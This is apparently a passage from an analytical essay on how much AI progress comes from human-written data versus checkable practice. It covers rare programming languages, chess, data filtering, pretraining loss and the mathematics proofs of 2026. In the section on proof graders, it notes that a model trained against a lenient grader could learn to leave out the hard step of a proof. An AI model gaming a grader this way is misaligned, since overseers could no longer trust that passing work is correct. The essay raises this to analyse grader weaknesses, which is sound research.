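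Even in these favourable conditions, practice in a field helps that field more than practice elsewhere. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with reinforcement learning on a mixture that added questions from law, the sciences and the humanities. The mixture gave better results outside mathematics.

All three experiments used small or mid-sized models and mostly tested transfer with questions that have a right answer. They show that practice on checkable work in one subject improves checkable work in another. The experiments didn't test whether a model that practised only mathematics would write contracts that experienced lawyers prefer, which would require lawyers to grade the contracts.

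### Why the lag is hard to measure

Tasks that are hard to train on are hard to test for the same reasons. Training a model to write contracts requires a reliable, cheap grader, and so does measuring how good its contracts are. Without one, researchers use few tasks, slow human judges and a coarse scale, which can make the lag look larger or smaller than it is.

Small tests and tests that every model fails hide progress, which makes other work seem further behind mathematics and code than it is. If a model passes three of ten judged tasks, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same 30% on METR's 228 tasks would narrow the range to between 24% and 36%. If a model could do one legal task in a thousand last year and can do one in a hundred today, it has improved tenfold, but it would probably score zero on a short test both times. Test designers also exaggerate the lag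 by favouring questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes is useless to them.

Disagreement between graders has a similar effect. If two lawyers would accept each other's contracts only 70% of the time, a model as good as either of them would also pass about 70% of the time. A reader used to tests with an answer key would count the other 30% as the model's failures. GDPval avoids this by having graders compare the model's work with human work, so their quirks affect both.

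Other errors make the lag look smaller than it is. People can overrate fluent work, as the graders did in the consulting experiment when they found wrong recommendations persuasive. Test designers prefer tasks with a complete brief, which removes much of the difficulty of a real job. Some flaws show up only after years, too late for any grader to count them.

Epoch AI's general index accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1. This rule is reasonable, but it can leave out work that people judge. Epoch AI says it excludes contests in which people vote for the better of two answers and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. Epoch AI offers separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all fields in which a program can check much of the work.

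METR's human completion times also make the models look more capable than they are. The people METR hires to do the tasks know nothing about the project beforehand, and METR says they probably take longer than a professional would in an ordinary job. A 27-hour horizon is therefore closer to 27 hours of work for a new employee than for someone who has spent a year on the project. The experienced employee would need less time, though nobody has measured how much less.

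## Whether ability follows the amount of human writing

If progress depends on the amount of human-made data, a model should be best at the things people have written about most. Researchers have tested this on trivia questions, programming languages, chess and pretraining as a whole. The narrow tests are cleaner because researchers can count the documents that mention a poet's birthplace, but not those that teach good judgement.

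### Facts and simple tasks

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2023). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Common facts might also be easier for some other reason, so the group deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy on those questions fell.

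A model can only learn an isolated fact from text that contains it. Arithmetic is different because one rule covers every pair of numbers, so a model that had learned the rule would do as well on rare numbers as on common ones. Early models did worse on rare numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), by Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, compared problems using the most frequent tenth of numbers in the training text with problems using the rarest tenth. In the most extreme case, accuracy differed by more than 70 percentage points.

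McCoy, Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4 (*Embers of Autoregression*, 2023). They asked the model to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whatever the message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, than with shifts that hardly anyone uses.

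In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Learning to reason at length had weakened the link between frequency and accuracy but had not removed it.

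Current models can also decode a cipher by writing a short program, or look up a rare fact with a search engine. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that a model given a relevant document depends much less on how often the fact appeared in training. The frequency studies are therefore good evidence about what a model remembers, but weaker evidence about what it can work out or find.

### Common and rare programming languages

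Comparing programming languages is a better way to judge whether ability follows the amount of human writing, because a researcher can set the same problem in several languages and check every answer with the same tests. Checking is then equally easy in every language, but the amount of published code varies enormously.

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into nine languages. They counted how many problems were solved at the first attempt by each of four models that are now old: GPT-4o, o3-mini and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

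| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language, July 2025 | Share solved, depending on the model and language |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

In these results, ability rises with the amount of code, but very unevenly. Python has about 22 times as many repositories as R, yet the best score in the middle group is only five points below the best score in the top group. Scores collapse in the bottom group. Gleam and MoonBit are new languages, and GitHub held only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones before March 2024, the latest known training data cutoff among the four models. A model seems to need some minimum amount of text in a language, after which more text brings diminishing gains. The ranges pool several models and languages, so they do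 not show where the minimum lies.

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models the two new languages. Putting examples or documentation in the request helped less than further pretraining on code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, which raised the score to about 15%. But further pretraining damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so they worked on the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow instructions, and repaired the result with arithmetic on the parameters:

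$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base, after Gleam}}+\left(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the change that instruction training made to the original base model. Adding it to the base model trained on Gleam produced a model that could both follow instructions and write Gleam, and the same method worked for MoonBit. Training on a few thousand repositories thus raised the models from solving almost none of the problems to solving more than 25%, still below the weakest result for Racket and the languages grouped with it. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning against the tests, the approach that follows from the checking view.

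Translation can supply some of the missing text. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers the rare programming language Pharo, describes a method that translates Python programs into less common languages and trains models on the result. This improved the models' code considerably, although several studies still find a gap between common and rare languages.

Programming languages that people use at work but rarely publish code in pose a problem closer to that of law and finance. *IndustryCode* (2026) reports weak results in Stata, which economists use for statistics, and MATLAB, which engineers use, even for the GPT-5 series and Claude 4.5. It attributes these results to a shortage of public code, since much Stata and MATLAB code stays inside companies and universities. This is plausible, but Stata also works differently from Python, because each command depends on what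 earlier commands have left in memory. The comparison does not separate the two causes.

*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that scores do not rise with how widely people use a programming language. Its example is a Qwen model that solved 2.35% of problems in PHP, which the paper classes as less used, and 2.05% in Java. Both scores are so close to zero that a gap of 0.3 points means little. Programmers have also published a great deal of PHP, so the training text may contain a lot of it even if current use is modest.

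The most extreme tests use languages that their inventors made awkward on purpose. A program in Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and one in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) has 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in five such languages with the full documentation in the request, even with worked examples or up to five rounds of error messages. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models were held back by their unfamiliarity with the languages themselves.

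Within months, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* overturned most of that conclusion. Aman Sharma, Paras Chopra and a third researcher gave agents that could write files and run programs the same kind of problems in four of the languages. GPT-5.4, which had scored near zero, solved nearly all of them.

| Language | Public repositories tagged with its name | GPT-5.4 without tools, best method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
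|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 was the same model in both tests, so the difference came from what it could do while working. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strong agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the target language. They ran that code in the language's interpreter and used the results to correct their programs. This let them work in Python, which has more published code than almost any other language, instead of a language with almost none. When the researchers forbade this method, scores fell sharply.

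This result fits neither of the earlier predictions for a new language with tests but few programs. Under the data view, models should have been weak until many examples existed, but GPT-5.4 needed very few. Under the checking view, success should have come after a developer trained a model on the language, but there is no commercial reason to train on Shakespeare. A capable model can apparently apply skills from a well-documented field to a barely documented one if it can check its own work as it goes. Human writing still matters in this account, but it doesn't have to be about the task itself.

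Weaker models mostly failed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages against 99.7% for GPT-5.4, although the six agents in the test were within seven points of one another on a standard benchmark of Python repairs. Tests in languages with little published text thus reveal differences between models that tests in common languages miss. The problems were also small, and every language had a complete manual and a free interpreter. A task such as negotiating with a particular supplier has no published manual and no program that reports mistakes.

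### Chess and the quality of the record

Chess helps distinguish the amount of human writing from its quality. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included move-by-move records of chess games. OpenAI selected these games for quality, including only those between players rated 1,800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Karpathy credits the addition of this data for GPT-4's improvement at chess.

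Training on the games did not guarantee that every version of the model would play well. In September 2023, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's models against chess programs. A GPT-3.5 model that continued text, rather than chatting, played at a rating of about 1,750, though it made an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat version of GPT-4 was much less dependable. GPT-4 had certainly seen strong games, so something in its later training or in the chat format must have made the skill harder to draw out. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model with and without the games, so the size of their effect is unknown.

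Chess also shows that imitation does not strictly limit a model to the level of the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models only on games by players below a fixed rating, and some of the models played better than every player in their training data. The trick is a setting called temperature, τ, which changes how a model chooses among moves. If the model has learned that players choose move *m* with probability *p*(*m*), it plays that move with probability

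$$p_\tau(m)=\frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p(k)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the right move and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copied them with τ at 1 would find the right move 40% of the time. With τ at 0.25, it would do so 98% of the time, because no single mistake is as popular as the right move. Lowering τ works like taking a vote among thousands of players, and it fails wherever most of them make the same mistake.

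The same reasoning could apply to professional work where errors are scattered. It would not apply to a clause that most contracts get wrong, or to a skill that no one in the record has.

### More text or better text

In the broadest experiment on data, Patel and Han compared model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. This seems to favour the view that ability follows human writing, though that depends on what had changed about the data.

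The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. The collections of 2025 draw on copies of the whole public web and use much better filters. One of them, Ultra-FineWeb, used a classifier (a small model that sorts items into groups) trained to predict which pages would improve a language model. So the collections grew and were better selected at the same time.

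By a rough calculation, the size of the text collections probably hardly mattered in this experiment. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla scaling law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. With 10¹⁹ operations, the most that Patel and Han used, that means training a model of about 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. Even the smallest collection held more text than that. If they divided the operations in roughly this way, the models trained on 2025 data got better-chosen pages but no more text than those trained on 2019 data.

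The twelvefold gain supports Von Werra's view that curation is much of what makes a model good. It doesn't support the simpler idea that ability rises with the amount of human writing, because each model read about the same amount. Better text also helped old recipes about as much as new ones, since adding the separate effects of data and recipes together accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

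Filtering raises average quality but, unlike new writing, shrinks the supply of text, so a large enough training run has to repeat what is left. Suppose the public web offers 300 trillion usable tokens and a filter keeps the best tenth. A run that needs 100 trillion tokens must then use each page more than three times. With a filter that keeps only the best hundredth, it would use each page 33 times, and Patel and Han note that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. The best filter therefore becomes less strict as models grow, which is another reason to expect the twelvefold gain to shrink at the scale of the leading models.

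The amount of human writing does not limit synthetic text, since a model can write as much as a company will pay for. But synthetic text adds new information only when something outside the model supplies it, such as a verifier that rejects wrong programs, an experiment or an expert's correction. Rewriting an encyclopedia article as ten questions and answers makes the facts easier to learn but adds none. Translating Python programs into Gleam carries skills from a language with plenty of training text to one with little. On its own, synthetic text can therefore fill gaps in coverage where the knowledge is recorded elsewhere, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

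Human writing on a neglected subject adds both facts and coverage, which makes it the most valuable of the three. It is also the only one that developers cannot produce simply by spending more on computing.

### Forecasts of exhausted text

In 2022 Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. It revised the forecast in 2024, after finding that ordinary web text works well for training if it is filtered, and that training on it several times helps. It now estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. If the largest training set holds 15 trillion tokens and grows two and a half times a year, it reaches 300 trillion in a little over three years. Because the growth is exponential, even a stock ten times as large would last only two and a half years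 longer.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the idea in a December 2024 talk. He compared data to fossil fuel, noted that there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. At the time, the leading companies seemed to be getting less from larger pretraining runs, and reinforcement learning was becoming the main source of progress.

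The forecasts were about the supply of text, not about whether models would stop improving when it ran out. They look roughly right about the supply. Patel's figure of tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens for the leading models of mid-2026 is in the range of Epoch AI's estimate of the entire stock, although some of those tokens are repeats or synthetic. If a lack of text were going to halt pretraining, the effect should be visible by now.

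### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most directly relevant measurement is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist gives the pretraining loss of successive models going back to GPT-3.5. This loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* that training minimises, measured on text the models have not seen. A lower loss means better prediction.

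Pachocki makes the broadest version of the claim that ability comes from human text. He describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of his figures. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token.

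| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

METR fitted two straight lines to the series. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop as large as the one from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier pace and takes about one year at the new pace. The ratio is uncertain because there are only 13 models. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår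 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Gains from pretraining have plainly not stopped. The fastest improvement in the series came just when the forecasts expected the supply of text to tighten, so a lack of text did not prevent it. But a larger model, better filtering, synthetic text, a better recipe and more human writing would all lower the loss, and the series does not show where the improvement came from. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which OpenAI left out.

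More computing could have improved models a great deal without any new text. Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to a hundred times more tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. For a fixed budget and the published exponents, this makes the error due to the model's size about 3.4 times the error due to limited text. A developer can therefore get a much lower loss by training a bigger model on the same text. The 3.4 figure is only a guide, because the law dates from 2022.

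#### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, offers a plain explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved its problems, it applied two years of accumulated research all at once and then used computing power that it had not been able to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition, and that model appeared close to the bend in METR's chart. On this reading the steep fall is a company catching up, and it should slow once the delayed gains run out.

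The flat stretch before the bend supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives more support. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If a new source of data or a general speed-up of research had caused the bend, it should be about as sharp at both companies. However, the companies measure loss on different text, so nobody can compare the two curves directly.

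Some of the bend might come from how loss is measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 100 and the old tokeniser cuts it into 100 pieces, the average is 1.0. If the new one cuts it into 90 longer pieces, the average is 1.11, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case the chart would understate progress in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out text.

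#### Loss and ability

Ability kept improving in the years when prediction stayed flat, so it does not simply follow prediction. Reasoning models arrived in those years, and METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

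The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR sped up at the same point. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of working. OpenAI's models before 2026 may have gained mostly from that skill and later ones more from prediction, which would have let the indexes rise steadily while the source of the gains changed.

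Pretraining still matters despite both mismatches. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as helping the model access it. The data from 2023 to 2025 show that better access can sustain progress for years while the knowledge hardly improves. They do not show how long this could continue, and the most striking results in mathematics came after prediction had started to improve again. Pachocki linked those results to a loss of 0.76 only after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

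#### A test made of code

OpenAI measured all 13 models on code from its own internal projects because public benchmarks and web pages leak into training data, and a model that has already seen a text predicts it too well. According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells software to AI developers, the GPT-4.5 team avoided this problem by using OpenAI's private code, which was deliberately kept out of the training data.

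But the choice means the series measures prediction in the field where human writing is most plentiful and practice on checkable tasks is easiest. A developer could also lower its loss on code by adding more code to its training data, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions of this kind. That might not make a model any better at predicting a contract or a nurse's notes, and could make it slightly worse if the code displaced other text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is therefore not evidence that models have improved as quickly at predicting what lawyers, doctors or managers write.

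Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a language model predicts each of 546 kinds of text, including a hundred Reddit forums and a range of programming languages. If the leading companies published their models' prediction errors for each kind of text, with private contracts, clinical notes and management reports among the categories, outsiders could see whether the acceleration of 2026 reached beyond code. If it did, the supply of public text would matter less for those fields than the data view implies. If the errors fell only for code, more computing and better filtering would not be enough for the other fields.

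Work that people seldom write down, such as negotiation, would still go unmeasured, because companies have no text to hold out.

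## How much human data the advances in mathematics needed

Mathematics has both a large written record and reliable automatic checking, so either could explain AI's fast progress in it. Experiments that leave out some of the human data can help separate the two explanations. Developers have trained models without worked solutions, with few examples of formal proof, and even with problems that the models made up, and the results give some idea of how much each human contribution matters.

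### From collected text to practice

In 2024 researchers usually improved a model's mathematics by collecting more mathematical text. For Qwen2.5-Math, released that September, Alibaba's researchers trained a classifier to find mathematical web pages and had an earlier model write more questions and solutions. This specialised text let the version with 7 billion parameters score 55.4% on MATH, a test of school competition problems. Meta's general model Llama 3.1, nearly sixty times larger at 405 billion parameters, scored 53.8%.

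Part of that score came from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model the first 60% of each question in a 500-question sample of MATH, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. It completed none word for word on a test released after the model.

This also affects how to read experiments with reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues had the same model practise mathematics while a program gave out rewards at random. Its accuracy on the 500 questions still rose by about 21 percentage points, against about 29 when the reward depended on a right answer. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so they must have strengthened habits that the model already had from its training text. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards helped on newly generated arithmetic,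 which no web page contained. Practice can therefore produce a large gain on an old test mostly by helping the model make better use of what people had already written.

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, is the best-known attempt to do without worked solutions. DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. For mathematics it used about 26,000 exam and competition questions with known final answers, and a program checked the model's answers against them. The model saw no demonstrations of reasoning during this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

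The final answers to 26,000 questions contain about as much text as a novel, which is almost no human data compared with the trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5-Math. Practice can therefore work without anyone writing solutions for it.

DeepSeek's model had still trained on human writing before it began practicing. Any large collection of web pages includes many worked solutions, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its collection also included many answers written by OpenAI's models. That earlier training matters because practice works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and this model could already answer 15.6% of them at the start. DeepSeek also tried the method on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on AIME.

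R1-Zero's output was hard to read and tended to mix languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on a small set of readable examples before it began practising. Developers could leave out only the human text written specially to teach reasoning. Nobody has shown the same result with a model trained on little mathematics.

### Eighty million formal problems

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, had much less human work to imitate because it wrote its proofs in Lean. Its main human source was Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library of formal mathematics. DeepMind pretrained the model on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Those steps were far too few for the model to reach olympiad level by imitation.

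DeepMind trained a model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean so that AlphaProof could practise on them. The translator produced multiple versions of each, turning about a million human-written problems into about 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and training made the successful steps more likely.

The translations did not have to be faithful. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that *n*² − *n* is always even, and the translator mistakenly writes that it is always divisible by 4. The new statement is false, since *n* = 2 gives 2, but AlphaProof could still train on it by disproving it, and Lean could check the disproof as reliably as a proof. In a field without a checker, a mistake of this kind would have put a wrong answer into the training data.

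At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth, and together they reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

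AlphaProof also did without human-supplied answers, which R1-Zero had needed, so the human contribution shrank to a supply of good starting problems. The million human problems were harder to replace. Somebody thought each textbook or contest problem was solvable and worth solving, whereas most statements that a program could generate at random in Lean are trivial, false for dull reasons, or far too hard.

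### Graders for proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check, but a model can grade their proofs instead. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%.

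Those numbers make the grader look more reliable than it would be as a source of rewards. If one attempt in ten is correct, a grader that accepted 87.7% of correct proofs and rejected 87.7% of flawed ones would give fewer than half of its rewards to correct proofs.

The grader's mistakes were also systematic. Naik and colleagues describe one case in which it repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, and another in which it filled in a missing argument and then accepted the proof. A model that practised against such a grader could learn to leave out the hard step. The best remedy Naik and colleagues found uses this tendency to fill gaps by telling the grader to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With the strictest single instruction, the grader caught 108 of 140 flawed proofs, and with twelve different instructions it caught 137 in total, but strict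 instructions also made it reject up to 37% of correct proofs. Accepting a proof if eight of twelve gradings approved it raised one small model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the tests.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) this way. It had experts score proofs, trained a grader on the scores, and used the grader to train a model to write proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad and, with a lot of computing per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest. The experts' scores replaced most of the demonstrations. Scores are still human data, but an expert can score a proof much faster than write one.

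Research problems are harder to grade. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, with ten problems they had requested from colleagues in many fields. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that they paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days to do work that takes a journal half a year or more. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that used the same model, but let it consult a "council" of other companies' models when it was stuck, got six or seven. Ten problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the graders had trouble deciding the borderline cases. But the council added no new human mathematics, so better criticism from models may have led to as many as two more correct solutions.

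### Problems that a model sets itself

The only thing people still contribute to practice is the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this contribution too. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote small Python programs and set itself puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output. Running the program showed whether each answer was right. Two versions of the model gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, which they had not practised.

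A small experiment from a Swedish software firm looks more closely at where such gains come from. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write programs in the language Lua and predict four times what each would print. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program joined a pool of training examples, with the interpreter's output as the right answer. Each of three rounds added twice as many programs as the one before, and each time Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool. On an exam of 2,340 new programs, accuracy went as follows:

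| Programs in the pool | Accuracy on the new exam |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% |
| 900 | 13.8% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% |

To check whether the improved models had become better at setting problems, Schröder had the original model propose all 2,100 programs. Training on those gave 14.6%, and the difference of 2.1 points was inconclusive. Most of the gain therefore came from having more checked problems, and it is unclear whether the improved models set better ones. The method brought no gain on tasks from real software projects or for an agent with 27 billion parameters, and three earlier versions of the experiment had missed the targets he had set in advance.

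Nobody wrote the problems or the answers in Schröder's experiment, but people had written the interpreter, the text on which Alibaba had pretrained the model, and the Lua manual that supplied the topics. The experiment shows that practice on problems a model sets itself can work, but not how far it can go, because the model was small and its score of 16.7% was low. The experiment also used programs whose output an interpreter can compute, and finding a mathematical problem worth solving is a different skill.

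### What people supplied to the proofs of 2026

The famous results of 2026 came from much stronger models. The companies have said far more about the searches than about the training data, so their accounts show what people contributed during the searches but not how many experts had written examples or marked proofs beforehand.

| Result | What people did during the search | What the models did |
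|---|---|---|
| New bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (August) | A non-mathematician set the task and sent encouragement | About 60 agents worked for a day and a half |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI staff set the versions of the problem, added easier ones, moved agents between problems and had a model merge their findings | About 10,000 agents at once reached a proof in 88 hours |
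| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A professional number theorist chose the ideas to combine and the setting in which to combine them | Claude worked out most of the rest |

The August result needed the least guidance. The Riemann hypothesis is that, for a certain function, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic says a staff member, Jarred Sumner, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and his later messages were mostly variants of "keep going".

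Claude found the new bound by combining published work. This included a recent series of papers that showed how to use a 1973 technique without assuming the hypothesis, and a 2000 paper by the number theorist Enrico Bombieri. Claude needed these papers but no mathematical guidance during the search. People had also set the record of 41.6%, so the model knew that a larger number would count as progress.

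#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. Two ask for a proof that this never happens, and two ask for a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave the two kinds of version to separate groups of agents, so that nobody had to guess which was true. The proof shows that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

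The staff made several other choices. They began with every open Millennium problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and added some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier ones, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful findings and share them. Most of this is management, and a program could do much of it by following a rule such as "move agents to the problem most similar to one they have just solved", though somebody would have to notice which problems are similar.

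The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. According to Scientific American, the AI used an approach based on an outside force, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed. The 88 hours therefore came after years of specialised human work.

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI started only after news of their progress reached it, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI confirms that rumours prompted the effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data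 from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The rumour alone matters for the question of human data, because even a vague report that someone has solved a famous problem is a reason to spend 130 billion tokens on it.

#### Results from a single prompt

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams puts the number at 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that reports 377, most of them from a single prompt. For these results, people supplied the question and the published literature but gave no guidance along the way.

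A list of successes does not show how often a single prompt fails. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March, in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, that systematic trials on a collection of open problems by Paul Erdős succeeded on 1 or 2% of the problems. At 2%, getting 377 results would take attempts at nearly 19,000 problems. The October model was much stronger than the models available in March, so the real number of attempts was probably smaller. Knowing that number would show how far guidance has become unnecessary.

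#### The Riemann hypothesis

In his announcement of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz reprints at length, Alpöge says that he, by contrast, thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right situation to apply them. He writes that Claude then "began to leave me in awe". For instance, Claude proposed how long a certain chain of constructions should be, a proposal Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

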